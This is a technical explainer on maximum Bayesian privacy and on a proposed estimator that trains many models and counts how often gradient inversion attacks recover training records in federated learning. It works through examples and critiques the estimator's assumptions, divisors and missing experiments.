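# Estimating a trained model's worst-case privacy leakage from many mini-batch training runs

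## What does the ratio of posterior to prior probability measure?

A machine learning model consists mainly of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model does well on a collection of training examples, such as medical scans, photographs or typed messages. Because the parameters depend on these examples, someone who obtains them can sometimes work backwards and learn about a single example. Maximum Bayesian privacy measures the worst such leak. It compares how probable an attacker finds a training example before and after seeing the model, and takes the largest change that any example and any model could produce. Despite the name, a larger value means less privacy. Xiaojin Zhang, a computer scientist at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, and several co-authors have proposed estimating this number by training many models on small random samples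 of the data, attacking each model repeatedly, and counting how often the attack recovers each example.

### Training and attacking a model

A record is one training example, and a mini-batch is a small random sample of S records. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, starts from random parameter values. Each step draws a mini-batch, measures the model's error on it (the loss), and computes the gradient, which lists how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with a new mini-batch. If w stands for the parameters and η for the step size, one step replaces w with w − η × (average gradient over the mini-batch).

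Two runs on the same dataset almost never end at the same parameters, because their starting values and mini-batches differ. Even a toy dataset of 10 records has 120 possible mini-batches of size 3, so five steps of training can follow about 25 billion different sequences of mini-batches, even from the same starting values. A dataset therefore determines a probability distribution over models rather than a single model, and comparing probabilities depends on this.

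Zhang's group mostly considers federated learning, in which several parties, called clients, train one model together without sharing their records. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the basic version in *Deciphering the Interplay between Attack and Protection Complexity in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*. Each client computes a gradient on its own records and sends it to a central server, which averages the gradients, updates the shared model and sends the new model back. In their threat model, the server is also the attacker. It follows the protocol but may try to work out the clients' records from what they send. The released model w is whatever the attacker sees, whether parameters or a parameter update.

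The server uses gradient inversion. It makes up a candidate record, computes the gradient that record would have produced, and compares it with the gradient the client actually sent. It then repeatedly alters the candidate to shrink the difference. If the difference gets close to zero, the candidate often resembles the real record. An early attack of this kind, deep leakage from gradients, could reconstruct both images and text. The attack produces a reconstruction but no probability, so estimating a belief from such attacks requires an extra step to convert the reconstruction into a probability.

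### The ratio and Bayes' rule

Let d be a record the attacker is curious about. The prior, f(d), is the probability the attacker assigns to d before seeing the released model w, perhaps based on public statistics or an older leak. The posterior, f(d|w), is the probability the attacker assigns to d after seeing w. If the ratio f(d|w)/f(d) is 1, the attacker has learned nothing about d, and if it is 2, the attacker now considers d twice as probable as before.

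Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

f(d|w) = f(w|d) × f(d) / f(w).

Here f(w|d) is the probability that training produces w when d is the true record, and f(w) is the probability of w averaged over every record that the attacker considered possible, each weighted by its prior. (Real parameters vary continuously, so strictly these are probability densities, but the algebra is the same.) Dividing both sides by f(d) gives

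f(d|w) / f(d) = f(w|d) / f(w).

The ratio of posterior to prior probability measures how much seeing the trained model changes someone's belief that d is the record. By Bayes' rule, it equals how often training produces that model when d is the record, divided by how often training produces it overall. If a model turns up in 3 of every 1,000 training runs with d and in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, someone who sees it should triple the probability they give to d.

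This posterior is what an ideal attacker would believe after seeing the release. Calmon and Fawaz (2012), in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, assume that the attacker knows the prior, knows exactly how the release depends on the data, and has unlimited computing power. A real server using gradient inversion may infer far less. The formula has no term for the method of attack, so the quantity does not depend on it, though an estimate based on a particular attack does. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-learning Framework for Tuning Parameters of Protection Mechanisms*, instead write that the quantity depends on the attacking method as well as on the exposed information.

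The natural logarithm of the ratio, the log-ratio, is more convenient than the ratio, because doubling and halving then count as moves of equal size, +0.69 and −0.69. Maximum Bayesian privacy is the largest absolute log-ratio over all records and all possible released models:

ξ = max over d and w of | ln( f(d|w) / f(d) ) |.

Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Bridging Privacy and Robustness for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, state a two-sided bound in which the ratio lies between e^−ξ and e^ξ for every d and every w. With ξ = 0.1, no release can raise the probability of any record by more than about 10.5 percent of its prior value, or lower it by more than about 9.5 percent. With ξ = 3, a release can multiply or divide a record's probability by as much as about 20.

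### A one-bit example

Suppose a survey asks one embarrassing yes-or-no question. Each person answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4, a method called randomized response. Here d is the person's true answer and w is the answer they give. The attacker starts with a prior of 1/2 for yes and 1/2 for no.

When a person says yes, the probability that the true answer is yes rises from 1/2 to 3/4, a ratio of 1.5 and a log-ratio of ln 1.5 = 0.41. The probability that the true answer is no falls from 1/2 to 1/4, a ratio of 0.5 and a log-ratio of ln 0.5 = −0.69. Saying no gives the same two log-ratios with the answers swapped, so the largest absolute value, ξ, is 0.69. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of 1.5 is also the probability that a person whose true answer is yes says yes (3/4), divided by the probability that any person says yes (1/2).

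It may seem odd that the answer which lost probability sets the value of ξ. The reason is that the upward side has a ceiling and the downward side has no floor. A posterior cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/f(d), which is 2 under an even prior. A posterior can, however, come as close to zero as one likes. Making people more truthful shows the effect:

| Probability of a truthful answer | Log-ratio of the answer given | Log-ratio of the other answer | ξ |
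|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | −3.91 | 3.91 |
| 1.00 | 0.69 | −∞ | ∞ |

As truthfulness rises from 90 to 99 percent, the upward log-ratio barely changes, but ξ more than doubles. At 100 percent truthfulness, ξ is infinite because an answer of "yes" rules out a true answer of "no".

ξ also depends on the prior. *Context-aware Data Aggregation with Localized Information Privacy* (Jiang, Li and Tandon, 2018) uses a survey about a disease that one person in ten has. If the survey follows the 3/4 rule, an answer of yes raises the probability of disease from 10 to 25 percent, a log-ratio of 0.92, and an answer of no lowers it from 10 to about 3.6 percent, a log-ratio of −1.03. ξ has risen from 0.69 to 1.03, although the survey procedure is the same. So ξ describes a release procedure together with a prior, and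 a value of ξ is hard to interpret without its prior.

With rare values, the largest log-ratio in magnitude can also be positive. In a survey method designed by Jiang and his co-authors, a person tells the truth with probability 1 − e^−ε and otherwise reports a value drawn at random from the prior. They had claimed that this keeps every log-ratio within ±ε, for any ε and any prior. Jiang, Li and Tandon (2024) withdrew that claim, but not the underlying privacy definition, in *Correction to "Local Information Privacy and Its Applications to Data Aggregation"*. Apart from the trivial case ε = 0, the claim holds only when ε is at least ln(1/p − 1), where p is the prior of the rarest value. For example, suppose p = 0.05 and the intended limit is ε = 1. A person who holds the rare value reports it about 65 percent of the time, while 5 percent of all people report it. The ratio is therefore 13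 and the log-ratio is 2.57, which exceeds the limit of 1. To meet the bound with this prior, ε has to be at least 2.94.

Information theorists, who call the log-ratio the "log-lift", have debated whether increases and decreases in probability should count equally. *Asymmetric Local Information Privacy and the Watchdog Mechanism* (2022) points out that very negative values are typically much less likely than very positive ones. Some of this follows from the definition, since the probability that d and w occur together equals f(d) × f(w) × the ratio, so a tiny ratio makes the event rare. The maximum does not account for this rarity. Zarrabian, Ding and Sadeghi (2023), in *On the Lift, Related Privacy Measures, and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs*, therefore allow a separate limit for each direction and find that this makes the released data more useful. *An Information Geometric Approach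 to Local Information Privacy* (2025) also considers a one-sided criterion, "max-lift", which limits only increases in probability.

However, Zarrabian and his co-authors also find that several popular measures limit only increases in probability and allow significant leakage through decreases. For a yes-or-no secret, ruling out one answer reveals the other, so a symmetric limit seems right. A symmetric limit is harder to defend for photographs. Suppose an attacker considers a million photographs equally probable. A release that excludes exactly one of them makes ξ infinite, although 999,999 candidates remain, whereas the log-ratio of a photograph that the attacker identifies with certainty is only 13.8. The meaning of a large ξ therefore depends on whether it came from an increase or a decrease in probability.

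### Differential privacy and average Bayesian privacy

People usually compare other privacy measures against differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Its definition leaves out the attacker's beliefs. A randomized procedure satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set B of possible outputs, the output is at most e^ε times as likely to fall in B under the first dataset as under the second. A small ε means that changing one record hardly changes what the procedure is likely to release.

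The relaxed form, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of that inequality. An output that is possible under one dataset but impossible under the other violates the pure definition for every ε. The relaxed definition allows such outputs as long as their total probability is at most δ. Maximum Bayesian privacy makes no such allowance, so a single rare output can determine ξ.

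Local differential privacy applies the pure limit to any two possible inputs, however much they differ. This can require much more noise than hiding a change to one person's data. Suppose an office publishes the average income of 1,000 people with random noise added. Replacing one person's income hardly moves the average, so modest noise hides the change, but replacing all 1,000 incomes can move the average from one end of its range to the other, and enough noise to hide that would also hide the average itself. In the one-bit survey, local differential privacy directly compares the probabilities of the same response under the two true answers. These are 3/4 and 1/4, a ratio of 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 whatever the prior. The belief ratio gave a smaller ξ because it compares each true answer with the average over both. The exact conversion between ξ and ε depends on conditions that come later.

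Average Bayesian privacy, the companion measure of Zhang's group, averages the attacker's posterior over the released models and then measures how far this average lies from the prior, so one extreme model has little effect. The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions lies from the midpoint between them. *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022) uses this distance because the divergence is symmetric and its square root obeys the triangle inequality. For a person in the one-bit survey whose true answer is yes, the attacker's average posterior for yes is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625. The prior is 0.5, so the distance is about 0.09, compared with 0.69 under the maximum measure. The average must be taken over the releases that this person's data would produce. If it were taken over everybody's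 releases, it would equal the prior, and the measure would be zero for any procedure.

### Where the quantity came from

The formula predates the name. In 2012 Calmon and Fawaz defined "information privacy" by the same two-sided bound, with a whole database in place of d and the answer to a query in place of w. They called the definition unwieldy but wrote that it "explicitly captures the ultimate goal in privacy". They also noted its relation to a 2003 definition by Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant.

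Jiang and colleagues applied the bound to a single person's answer in 2018 and called this localized information privacy. Each person perturbs their own answer before sending it, so nobody has to trust a curator to hold everyone's data and perturb the results, as in the older setting. *Local Information Privacy and Its Application to Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation* (2020) adds that the local version is more practical because it needs only a prior for one user, whereas the joint distribution of all users' data is too complex to write down. The 2018 definition divides the prior by the posterior, which makes no difference to a two-sided bound.

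Zhang's group arrived at the formula from the averaged measure. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Security and Utility in Federated Learning* (2022) defines "Bayesian privacy leakage", an average over released models, and suggests a maximum only over clients. A year later Zhang, Kang and colleagues used ξ, the maximum over records and models, in an upper bound on the averaged leakage, and called it maximum Bayesian privacy. They described it as similar to "maximum information leakage", another measure from Calmon and Fawaz. That comparison is slightly inaccurate, because maximum information leakage takes the worst output but still averages over the private data. Information privacy, from the same 2012 paper, has the same formula as ξ. Zhang and Chen then gave ξ its own definition, and in 2025 Zhang, Xu and colleagues restated it and credited the link with local differential privacy to the 2018 work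 on localized information privacy.

Over time, the release changed from survey answers to trained models. A survey answer follows a designed rule, so f(w|d) is a known number such as 3/4, and one can calculate ξ by hand. For trained models, ξ must be estimated, because nobody can write down the probability that stochastic gradient descent ends at one particular set of parameters.

### What d stands for

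The meaning of d varies throughout this literature. For Calmon and Fawaz, the private data are a whole database, and for Jiang and his co-authors, they are one person's answer. Zhang and Chen call d a "dataset" in their table of notation but treat it as a mini-batch in an appendix. In the 2023 paper by Zhang, Kang and colleagues, d is a record when the estimation begins. The set it belongs to is first a client's entire dataset and then, in the estimation algorithm, a mini-batch.

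This matters because the size of ξ depends on whether it is measured for a single record or a whole dataset. If 100 people answer the one-bit survey independently, ξ is 0.69 for each person's answer and 69 for the dataset of all 100 answers, because the log-ratios add up. A small ξ for whole datasets would also be a very strong property. By Bayes' rule, it would mean that training on any other possible dataset was almost as likely to produce the released model, so the model could hardly have learned anything from its own data. A useful model can still have a small ξ for single records.

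The unit also determines which event the prior refers to. f(d) can be the probability that an unknown record has the value d. The possible values exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to 1, and Zhang and Chen rely on this when they derive ξ from local differential privacy. f(d) can also be the probability that a given record was in the mini-batch. If a client with 100 records draws 10 at random, each has a probability of 0.1 of being in the mini-batch, and these probabilities add up to 10. The ratio of posterior to prior makes sense under either reading, as long as both probabilities refer to the same event.

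Finally, if d is one record in a mini-batch, f(w|d) depends on what the attacker knows about the other records. An attacker who has nine records of a mini-batch of ten and sees the exact average gradient can compute the gradients of those nine and subtract their contribution to get the gradient of the tenth. An attacker who knows none of the ten has to average over the possible values of the other nine, so the log-ratio for the tenth will usually be smaller.

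## How is the ratio estimated by training many models?

Nobody can write down the posterior for a trained model, so Zhang's group uses the share of successful attacks on each record as the attacker's posterior for that record. To measure this share, a tester who already has the records acts as the attacker and tries many times to reconstruct each one from a gradient.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues give the fullest version of the procedure, with one algorithm that trains the models and another that attacks them. Two later papers, one by Zhang and Chen and the other by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, give shorter versions with some changes.

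### The procedure

1. Train M models on the client's data. Each run starts from random parameters and takes R steps of stochastic gradient descent, drawing a new random mini-batch at every step. Call the final models w₁, …, w_M.
2. Choose a batch of S records to attack. The same batch serves for every model, and it need not be one of the mini-batches from step 1.
3. For each model w_m, compute the average gradient over the batch, g_m = (1/S) × Σ ∇L(w_m; x, y), where L is the loss and the sum runs over the S records. Then take one more training step, w′_m = w_m − η × g_m.
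4. Give g_m and w′_m to a gradient inversion attack and run it T times. Each attempt returns S reconstructed records.
5. Compare each reconstruction with the real record, using a similarity measure Ω. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, add one to that record's count, c_m(d).
6. Divide the count by the number of reconstructions: f̂(d|w_m) = c_m(d) / (S × T). The hat marks an estimate.
7. Divide by the prior, take the logarithm, and report the largest absolute value, using a single model called w*: ξ̂ = max over d of | ln( f̂(d|w*) / f(d) ) |.

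The attack in step 4 is deep leakage from gradients, which starts from random noise and searches for each record's content and label. The model, batch and gradient stay the same across all T attempts, so only the random starting point changes. The success rate κ is therefore the probability that a random starting point leads the search to the real record.

A candidate's gradient can be compared with the real one only if both are computed at the same parameters. The client computed the real gradient at w_m, but the algorithm passes w′_m to the attack. This is harmless if the attacker knows the step size η, because they can recover w_m by adding η × g_m to w′_m.

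For images, Zhang, Kang and colleagues suggest two similarity measures for step 5. The peak signal-to-noise ratio depends on the average squared difference between pixels, and the structural similarity index compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. Both are higher for more similar images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels means a typical error of 0.1 per pixel, and 30 decibels means about 0.03. They do not specify a threshold, although the choice can change the result completely. An attack that always scores 25 decibels has a success rate of 1 with a threshold of 20 decibels and 0 with a threshold of 30.

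The tester also has to supply the prior f(d), since no step estimates it. Only someone who has the real records can carry out step 5, so a client could run the procedure on its own data before joining a federated learning project, but the server could not. The attack receives the client's gradient without added noise or other protection, so ξ̂ applies to an unprotected release.

### One model for the maximum, M models for the average

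The procedure trains M models, yet step 7 uses only one. The other models are there for average Bayesian privacy, the companion measure. For that measure the authors average each record's estimate over all the models,

f̂(d) = (1/M) × [ f̂(d|w₁) + … + f̂(d|w_M) ],

and then compute how far this averaged posterior lies from the prior. Training many models is a natural way to estimate such an average, because each run is one random draw from the models that training could produce.

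A maximum over all possible models is harder to estimate, because a finite number of runs may miss the worst one. All three papers avoid the search with an assumption. They suppose that for every record d and every possible model w,

f(d|w*) / f(d) ≥ f(d|w) / f(d),

where w* is "the true model parameter". In words, no other model would raise the probability of any record more than w* does. The authors then drop the maximum over models from the definition of ξ and keep only the maximum over records. Whether the assumption holds, and whether it is enough to justify this step, is a separate matter.

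The algorithms do not specify which of the M trained models is w*. The most natural choice is the model that the client has actually trained and is about to release, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe w* as "the worst-case release". A tester could instead compute the log-ratios for all M models and report the largest. This would follow the definition of ξ more closely, but none of the three papers proposes it.

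So M does not appear in the formula for ξ̂. Training a thousand models instead of ten improves the estimate of the average measure but does not change ξ̂. In their error analysis, Zhang, Kang and colleagues remove the difference between the two uses by assuming that training always ends at w*. The average over models then equals the value at w*, and there is no variation between runs for the M models to capture.

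### An example with ten records

Suppose a client has ten records and sends the server the gradient of one of them, drawn at random. Then S = 1 and each record has a prior of 0.1. The tester takes a single model w*, puts each record in the batch in turn, and attacks it T = 200 times. Three of the records give these results:

| Recoveries in 200 attempts | Estimated posterior | Posterior divided by prior | Log-ratio |
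|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.6 | 6 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | −3.00 |

Suppose also that the attack recovers each of the other seven records 8 or 9 times, which gives log-ratios between −0.92 and −0.80. The largest absolute value is 3.00, from the record that the attack recovered least often, so ξ̂ = 3.00.

Better attacks on the first record would not change this, because even recovering it in all 200 attempts would give a log-ratio of only ln 10 = 2.30. With this prior and this T, any record that the attack recovers fewer than two times has a larger absolute log-ratio than a record that it recovers every time. If the attack never recovers some record, the formula takes the logarithm of zero and ξ̂ is infinite.

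The same counts affect average Bayesian privacy very differently. Let p be a record's averaged posterior, q its prior, and m the midpoint (p + q)/2. The record adds ½ × [ p ln(p/m) + q ln(q/m) ] to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the averages over the M models equaled the estimates above, the ten records would give a divergence of about 0.168, and the reported distance, which is its square root, would be 0.41. The record with 120 recoveries would contribute 0.099 of the 0.168, and the record with one recovery would contribute 0.026. If the attack had never recovered the second of these records, its contribution would have risen only to 0.035, while ξ̂ would have become infinite.

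The counts in this example total 200, so the ten estimates add up to 1, as probabilities over ten exclusive candidates should. The procedure doesn't guarantee this, because each record has its own batch and its own 200 attempts. If a stronger attack recovered all ten records every time, the estimates would add up to 10.

### Batches of several records

Dividing by S × T is the same as dividing by T only when S = 1, in which case the estimate is the observed success rate. The attack can recover a given record at most T times, so the estimate for that record cannot exceed 1/S.

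Zhang, Kang and colleagues divide by S × T so that the estimates for one batch add up to 1. They count every failed reconstruction toward a dummy record, d₀. If an attempt on a batch of ten recovers seven records, each of those seven counts rises by one and the dummy's count rises by three. After T attempts, the counts total S × T. In their error analysis, however, they divide by T alone.

The right divisor depends on which event the prior describes. If a client has 100 records and uses a batch of 10, the prior is 0.01 for a single unknown record being this one, and 0.1 for this record being in the batch. If the attack recovers the record in 60 of 200 attempts, its success rate is 0.3, so the estimated ratio is 30 with the first prior and 3 with the second.

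| Count of 60 divided by | With a prior of 0.01 | With a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| S × T = 2,000 | ratio 3, log-ratio 1.10 | ratio 0.3, log-ratio −1.20 |
| T = 200 | ratio 30, log-ratio 3.40 | ratio 3, log-ratio 1.10 |

Pairing S × T with priors that sum to 1 over the client's records is consistent, as is pairing T with priors that sum to S, and both give the same result. Swapping the priors raises or lowers the log-ratio by ln 10, which is a large error because the log-ratio is often between 0 and 4 in examples like these.

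Because the symbol for the set of records changes meaning, a tester could also make the mistake of reading it as the batch throughout. Suppose the batch has eight records and the tester spreads the prior evenly over them. If the attack recovers all eight in every attempt, each estimate and each prior is 1/8, so every log-ratio is zero. The tester would wrongly report ξ̂ = 0, meaning perfect privacy.

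For S greater than 1, step 5 also needs a rule for matching reconstructions to records. The average gradient does not depend on the order of the records, so the attack returns its reconstructions in no particular order. The algorithm compares each reconstruction with its corresponding record, but assumes the pairing is already known. A tester could, for instance, choose the pairing with the highest total similarity.

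### How the versions differ

| | Zhang, Kang and colleagues | Zhang and Chen | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Deep leakage from gradients | "Backward Iterative Alignment" | Deep leakage from gradients |
| Success | Similarity above a threshold | Described in two ways | Difference below a threshold |
| Dummy record | Yes | No | No |
| Symbol for the number of attempts | T | T | T_sim |

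The change of attack may matter more than it seems, because two attacks on the same model can produce different counts and so different values of ξ̂. Both "Backward Iterative Alignment" and deep leakage from gradients take two inputs, the updated parameters and the gradient.

Zhang and Chen first describe Ω as a comparison between the distributions of the recovered and original datasets. They suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and count a success when Ω exceeds a threshold. But this divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart, so the rule would reject a perfect recovery. The rule is also circular, because Ω takes the estimated posterior as an input, and the tester can compute that only after counting the successes. In their list of steps, Zhang and Chen instead compare individual records,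 as in the 2023 version, and a tester can carry out those steps.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues rename the number of attempts T_sim because T already stands for the number of search steps within an attack. But in the last step of their procedure, they divide by "iterations T multiplied by batch size S". Only T_sim makes sense there, because an attack that searches for 300 steps still produces one set of reconstructions.

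Zhang, Kang and colleagues add a variant for attackers who care more about a record's class, such as a diagnosis, than the record itself. Each time the attack recovers a record, the tester adds one to the count for its class. At the end, the tester divides each count by the number of classes times T. This can produce estimates above 1, which cannot be probabilities. For example, if a batch has five records in each of two classes and the attack recovers all ten every time, each class has a count of 5T, and dividing by 2T gives 2.5. Dividing by the batch size times T would instead give 0.5 for each class.

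### What the procedure costs

The method doesn't fix M, R, T or S, so the amount of computation depends on the values the tester chooses. Training takes M × R gradient steps. Testing one batch takes M × T attacks. Covering all N of a client's records requires attacking N/S batches, for a total of M × T × N/S attacks.

Almost all of the computation goes into the attacks. For a client with 1,000 records, batches of 10, and 200 attempts per batch, covering all the records takes 20,000 attacks per model, or 2 million attacks for M = 100 models. Each attack is an optimisation. If it needs 300 search steps, the attacks take 600 million steps in total, while training 100 models for 1,000 steps each takes only 100,000. A search step also takes more computation than a training step on the same batch, because the attack has to compute the candidate's gradient and then how that gradient would change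 with the candidate.

Estimating ξ alone takes much less computation, since it needs only w*. In this example, it requires one trained model and 20,000 attacks. Larger batches reduce the number of attacks further but make each one harder, because the search has to find more unknown pixels from a gradient of the same length.

To save work, Zhang, Kang and colleagues estimate the unprotected model's leakage once and put the result into a formula that gives the level of protection. A company could instead try out many settings, but the researchers say this "typically involves high computational cost and unintended privacy leakage".

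### No measured values

None of the three papers reports a value of ξ̂ for any model or dataset, or tests the estimator experimentally. Zhang, Kang and colleagues follow their algorithms with an error analysis, but it assumes that the constant computed from ξ̂ is already known, so their error theorems cover only the average measure. Zhang and Chen announce "empirical studies" in their introduction but leave empirical validation to future work in their conclusion.

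Zhang, Xu and colleagues bound the error of ξ̂ as the number of attempts grows, and write that their result "validates the practical applicability of our theoretical framework". But the result is a theorem that assumes the success rate equals the posterior at w*, and they too leave experiments on real datasets and models to future work. This is a notable gap in their argument, because they give the existence of estimation algorithms as one of two reasons for preferring maximum Bayesian privacy to local differential privacy.

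One could first test the estimate on a very small release, such as a single noisy number computed from a handful of possible records, by calculating ξ exactly and comparing it with the value estimated from the counts. A second test could keep the model and data fixed while varying the attack and the similarity threshold, to measure how much ξ̂ changes when the true ξ stays the same.

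## Do the estimator's assumptions hold?

With unlimited attempts, the observed success rates would converge to their true values. Even then, ξ̂ would equal ξ only if each record's success rate equalled an ideal attacker's posterior and the tested model w* were the one that leaks the most. The first condition holds only for an unusual kind of attack, and the second can hold for every record only if training leaks nothing.

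### Success rates and posteriors

A posterior is the probability of d given the release, whereas a success rate is the probability that the attack returns d given that d is the true record. The two can differ greatly, as the one-bit survey shows. When a person says yes, the true answer is yes with probability 3/4, so the most accurate attack always guesses yes for that response. Its success rate for the response is then 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Even with this optimal attack, the estimator would compute log-ratios of 0.69 and −∞, when the correct values are 0.41 and −0.69.

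An attack's success rate equals the posterior when the attack draws its answer at random from the posterior. For example, if the posterior is 3/4 for yes and 1/4 for no, an attacker who guessed in those proportions would produce the right numbers. Gradient inversion does not draw its answer this way. Its success rate depends on the step size, the number of search steps and how the attacker chooses random starting points, none of which appear in Bayes' rule.

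Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, attacked vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together. From different random starts, the search ended at different images with nearly identical gradients, and some were the real image with its patches jumbled. Suppose one start in five leads to the real image and the rest to jumbled ones. The success rate would be 0.2, but the posterior probability of the real image would be much higher, because anyone who knows what photographs look like would dismiss the jumbled versions.

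Even the number format can change an attack's success rate, though the release and its posterior stay the same. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested YOLOv8-nano, a small network that locates objects in images. The gradient mismatch varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between an uninformed starting image and the real one. Attacks in single-precision arithmetic failed for that reason alone, and they had to switch to double precision.

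A weak attack distorts ξ̂ in both directions. Suppose there are ten equally probable candidates, and the release identifies the real one with certainty. That record's true log-ratio is ln 10 = 2.30. With batches of one record, the estimate depends on the attack as follows:

| Success rate of the attack | Estimated log-ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 0.001 | −4.61 |

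As the attack gets weaker, the estimate first understates the leak, then falls to zero, and then becomes negative. Because ξ̂ uses absolute values, the last row counts as a larger leak than the first. The estimate can also exaggerate real decreases in probability. If noise in the release lowers a record's posterior from 0.1 to 0.05, its true log-ratio is −0.69, but an attack that recovers it once in 1,000 attempts would again give −4.61. ξ̂ is therefore neither a lower bound nor an upper bound on ξ.

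### The ceiling set by the batch size

Dividing the counts by S × T, as Zhang, Kang and colleagues do, limits each estimate to 1/S. With a uniform prior of 1/N over N records, the ratio is at most N/S, so

upward log-ratio ≤ ln(N/S).

For N = 50,000 and S = 32, the estimate is at most 0.03125 and the prior is 0.00002, so the ratio cannot exceed 1,562.5 and the log-ratio cannot exceed 7.35.

The published pseudocode loops from t = 0 to T, which makes T + 1 attempts, but still divides by S × T. Its exact ceiling is therefore (T + 1)/(S × T), which is 0.5 percent higher than 1/S when T = 200. Because the dummy record collects the failed reconstructions, the estimates for a batch add up to 1 + 1/T however well the attack works, so a total close to 1 is not evidence that the estimates are probabilities.

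The ceiling falls as the batch grows. These are the values for N = 50,000 when the attack recovers every record in every attempt:

| Batch size S | Estimate for each record | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.82 |
| 32 | 0.03125 | 7.35 |
| 1,024 | 0.00098 | 3.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.00002 | 0 |

A tester who compared batch sizes could mistake this decline for better privacy. In the last row, the estimator detects no leak even though the attacker has recovered the client's entire dataset.

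Whether zero is wrong for a batch containing the whole dataset depends on what the attacker already knew. A uniform prior over the client's 50,000 photographs describes an attacker who already has all of them and wants to know which one fills a randomly chosen place in the batch. Recovering a batch of 32 narrows the candidates from 50,000 to 32, so 7.35 is correct. If the batch is the whole dataset, this attacker learns nothing new, so zero is also correct. An attacker who had never seen the photographs would gain all 50,000, but the uniform prior does not describe that attacker.

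Large datasets also affect estimated decreases in probability. With N = 50,000, S = 32 and T = 200, a record that the attack recovers only once has an estimated ratio of 7.8 and a log-ratio of 2.06, so even a single success counts as an increase. These settings can produce a decrease only for a record that the attack never recovers, and that decrease is infinite.

### Is the released model the worst case?

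The estimator tests only w*, on the assumption that no other model gives any record a higher ratio. To see what this implies, take one record d and average its ratio over all possible models, weighting each by its probability f(w). By Bayes' rule, each term becomes f(w|d), so

Σ f(w) × f(d|w)/f(d) = Σ f(w|d) = 1,

where both sums run over all models w. For every record, then, the average ratio is 1.

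For each record d, the ratio of posterior to prior probability averages 1 over the models that training can produce, so the largest ratio is at least 1. If w* gives every record its largest ratio, then w* lowers no record's probability. It cannot raise any either, because the prior and the posterior each add up to 1 over all records, so every ratio at w* equals 1. Since 1 is then both the largest and the average ratio for each record, every other model that training can produce must also give a ratio of 1. The assumption therefore implies ξ = 0. The argument also works if f(d) is the probability that d was in the batch, because those probabilities add up to S both before and after the release.

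*Deciphering the Interplay between Local Differential Privacy, Average Bayesian Privacy* (Zhang, Fei and Chen, 2024) makes the same assumption about the true model. In a proof elsewhere in the paper, however, w* is the model that makes one particular record most probable, and a different model makes it least probable. That version is sound because each record can have its own worst model. In the survey, a response of yes raises the probability of a true yes the most, and a response of no does the same for a true no.

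A weaker assumption is that w* gives the largest ratio to the record the client really used, while other records become less probable. This is consistent, but it can also fail. For example, a quarter of people whose true answer is yes say no. That response gives the true answer a ratio of 0.5, whereas saying yes would have given it 1.5.

Even when the weaker assumption holds, it does not justify testing only w*, because ξ also covers records that the client did not use, and it covers decreases in probability as well as increases. In the survey with 90 percent truthful answers, for example, a truthful response gives the true answer its largest log-ratio, 0.59, but ξ is 1.61 because the other answer becomes much less probable. The estimator cannot detect this decrease because it counts only how often the attack recovers records that are in the batch.

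If the tester knew the exact posterior at w*, the largest log-ratio there would be a valid lower bound on ξ, and testing more models could only raise it. Replacing the posterior with a success rate loses this guarantee.

### What an attacker can recover from one gradient

Someone who downloads a finished model does not have the batch gradient that the attack requires, so ξ̂ does not apply to them. ξ̂ also leaves out part of what a federated learning server sees, because Zhang, Kang and colleagues assume that the attacker observes a single round of training. A server receives updates over many rounds and could combine them.

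An unprotected gradient has no randomness once the parameters and the batch are fixed. An attacker who has a list of N candidate records and sees the gradient of one can compute each candidate's gradient and look for the match. Unless two candidates have the same gradient, the posterior is 1 for one record and 0 for all the others, so the true ξ is infinite. With 32 records in a batch, there are far too many combinations to try, but ξ is defined for an attacker with unlimited computing power. A finite ξ̂ for an unprotected gradient therefore mostly reflects how hard the search is.

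Without a list of candidates, the gradient may not determine the batch. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, prove that under some smoothness conditions, other batches produce exactly the same update if the model has fewer parameters than the batch has input numbers. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, so a model with 25 million parameters would need a batch of at least 2,035 images to meet this condition. The proof only guarantees alternatives that are arbitrarily close to the real batch, and these could look identical to it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that the result does not rule out an accurate approximate reconstruction.

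Attacks on modern image models often fail even with a single image. Valadi and colleagues tested six families of image classifiers and three object detectors against a server that follows the protocol, and concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations, even at batch size one". Early demonstrations used much simpler networks.

All three detectors resisted the attack when clients trained in training mode, but YOLOv8-nano became vulnerable when they trained in inference mode. The mode changes how normalization layers rescale the numbers passing through a network. These layers use the mean and variance of the current batch in training mode and stored averages in inference mode.

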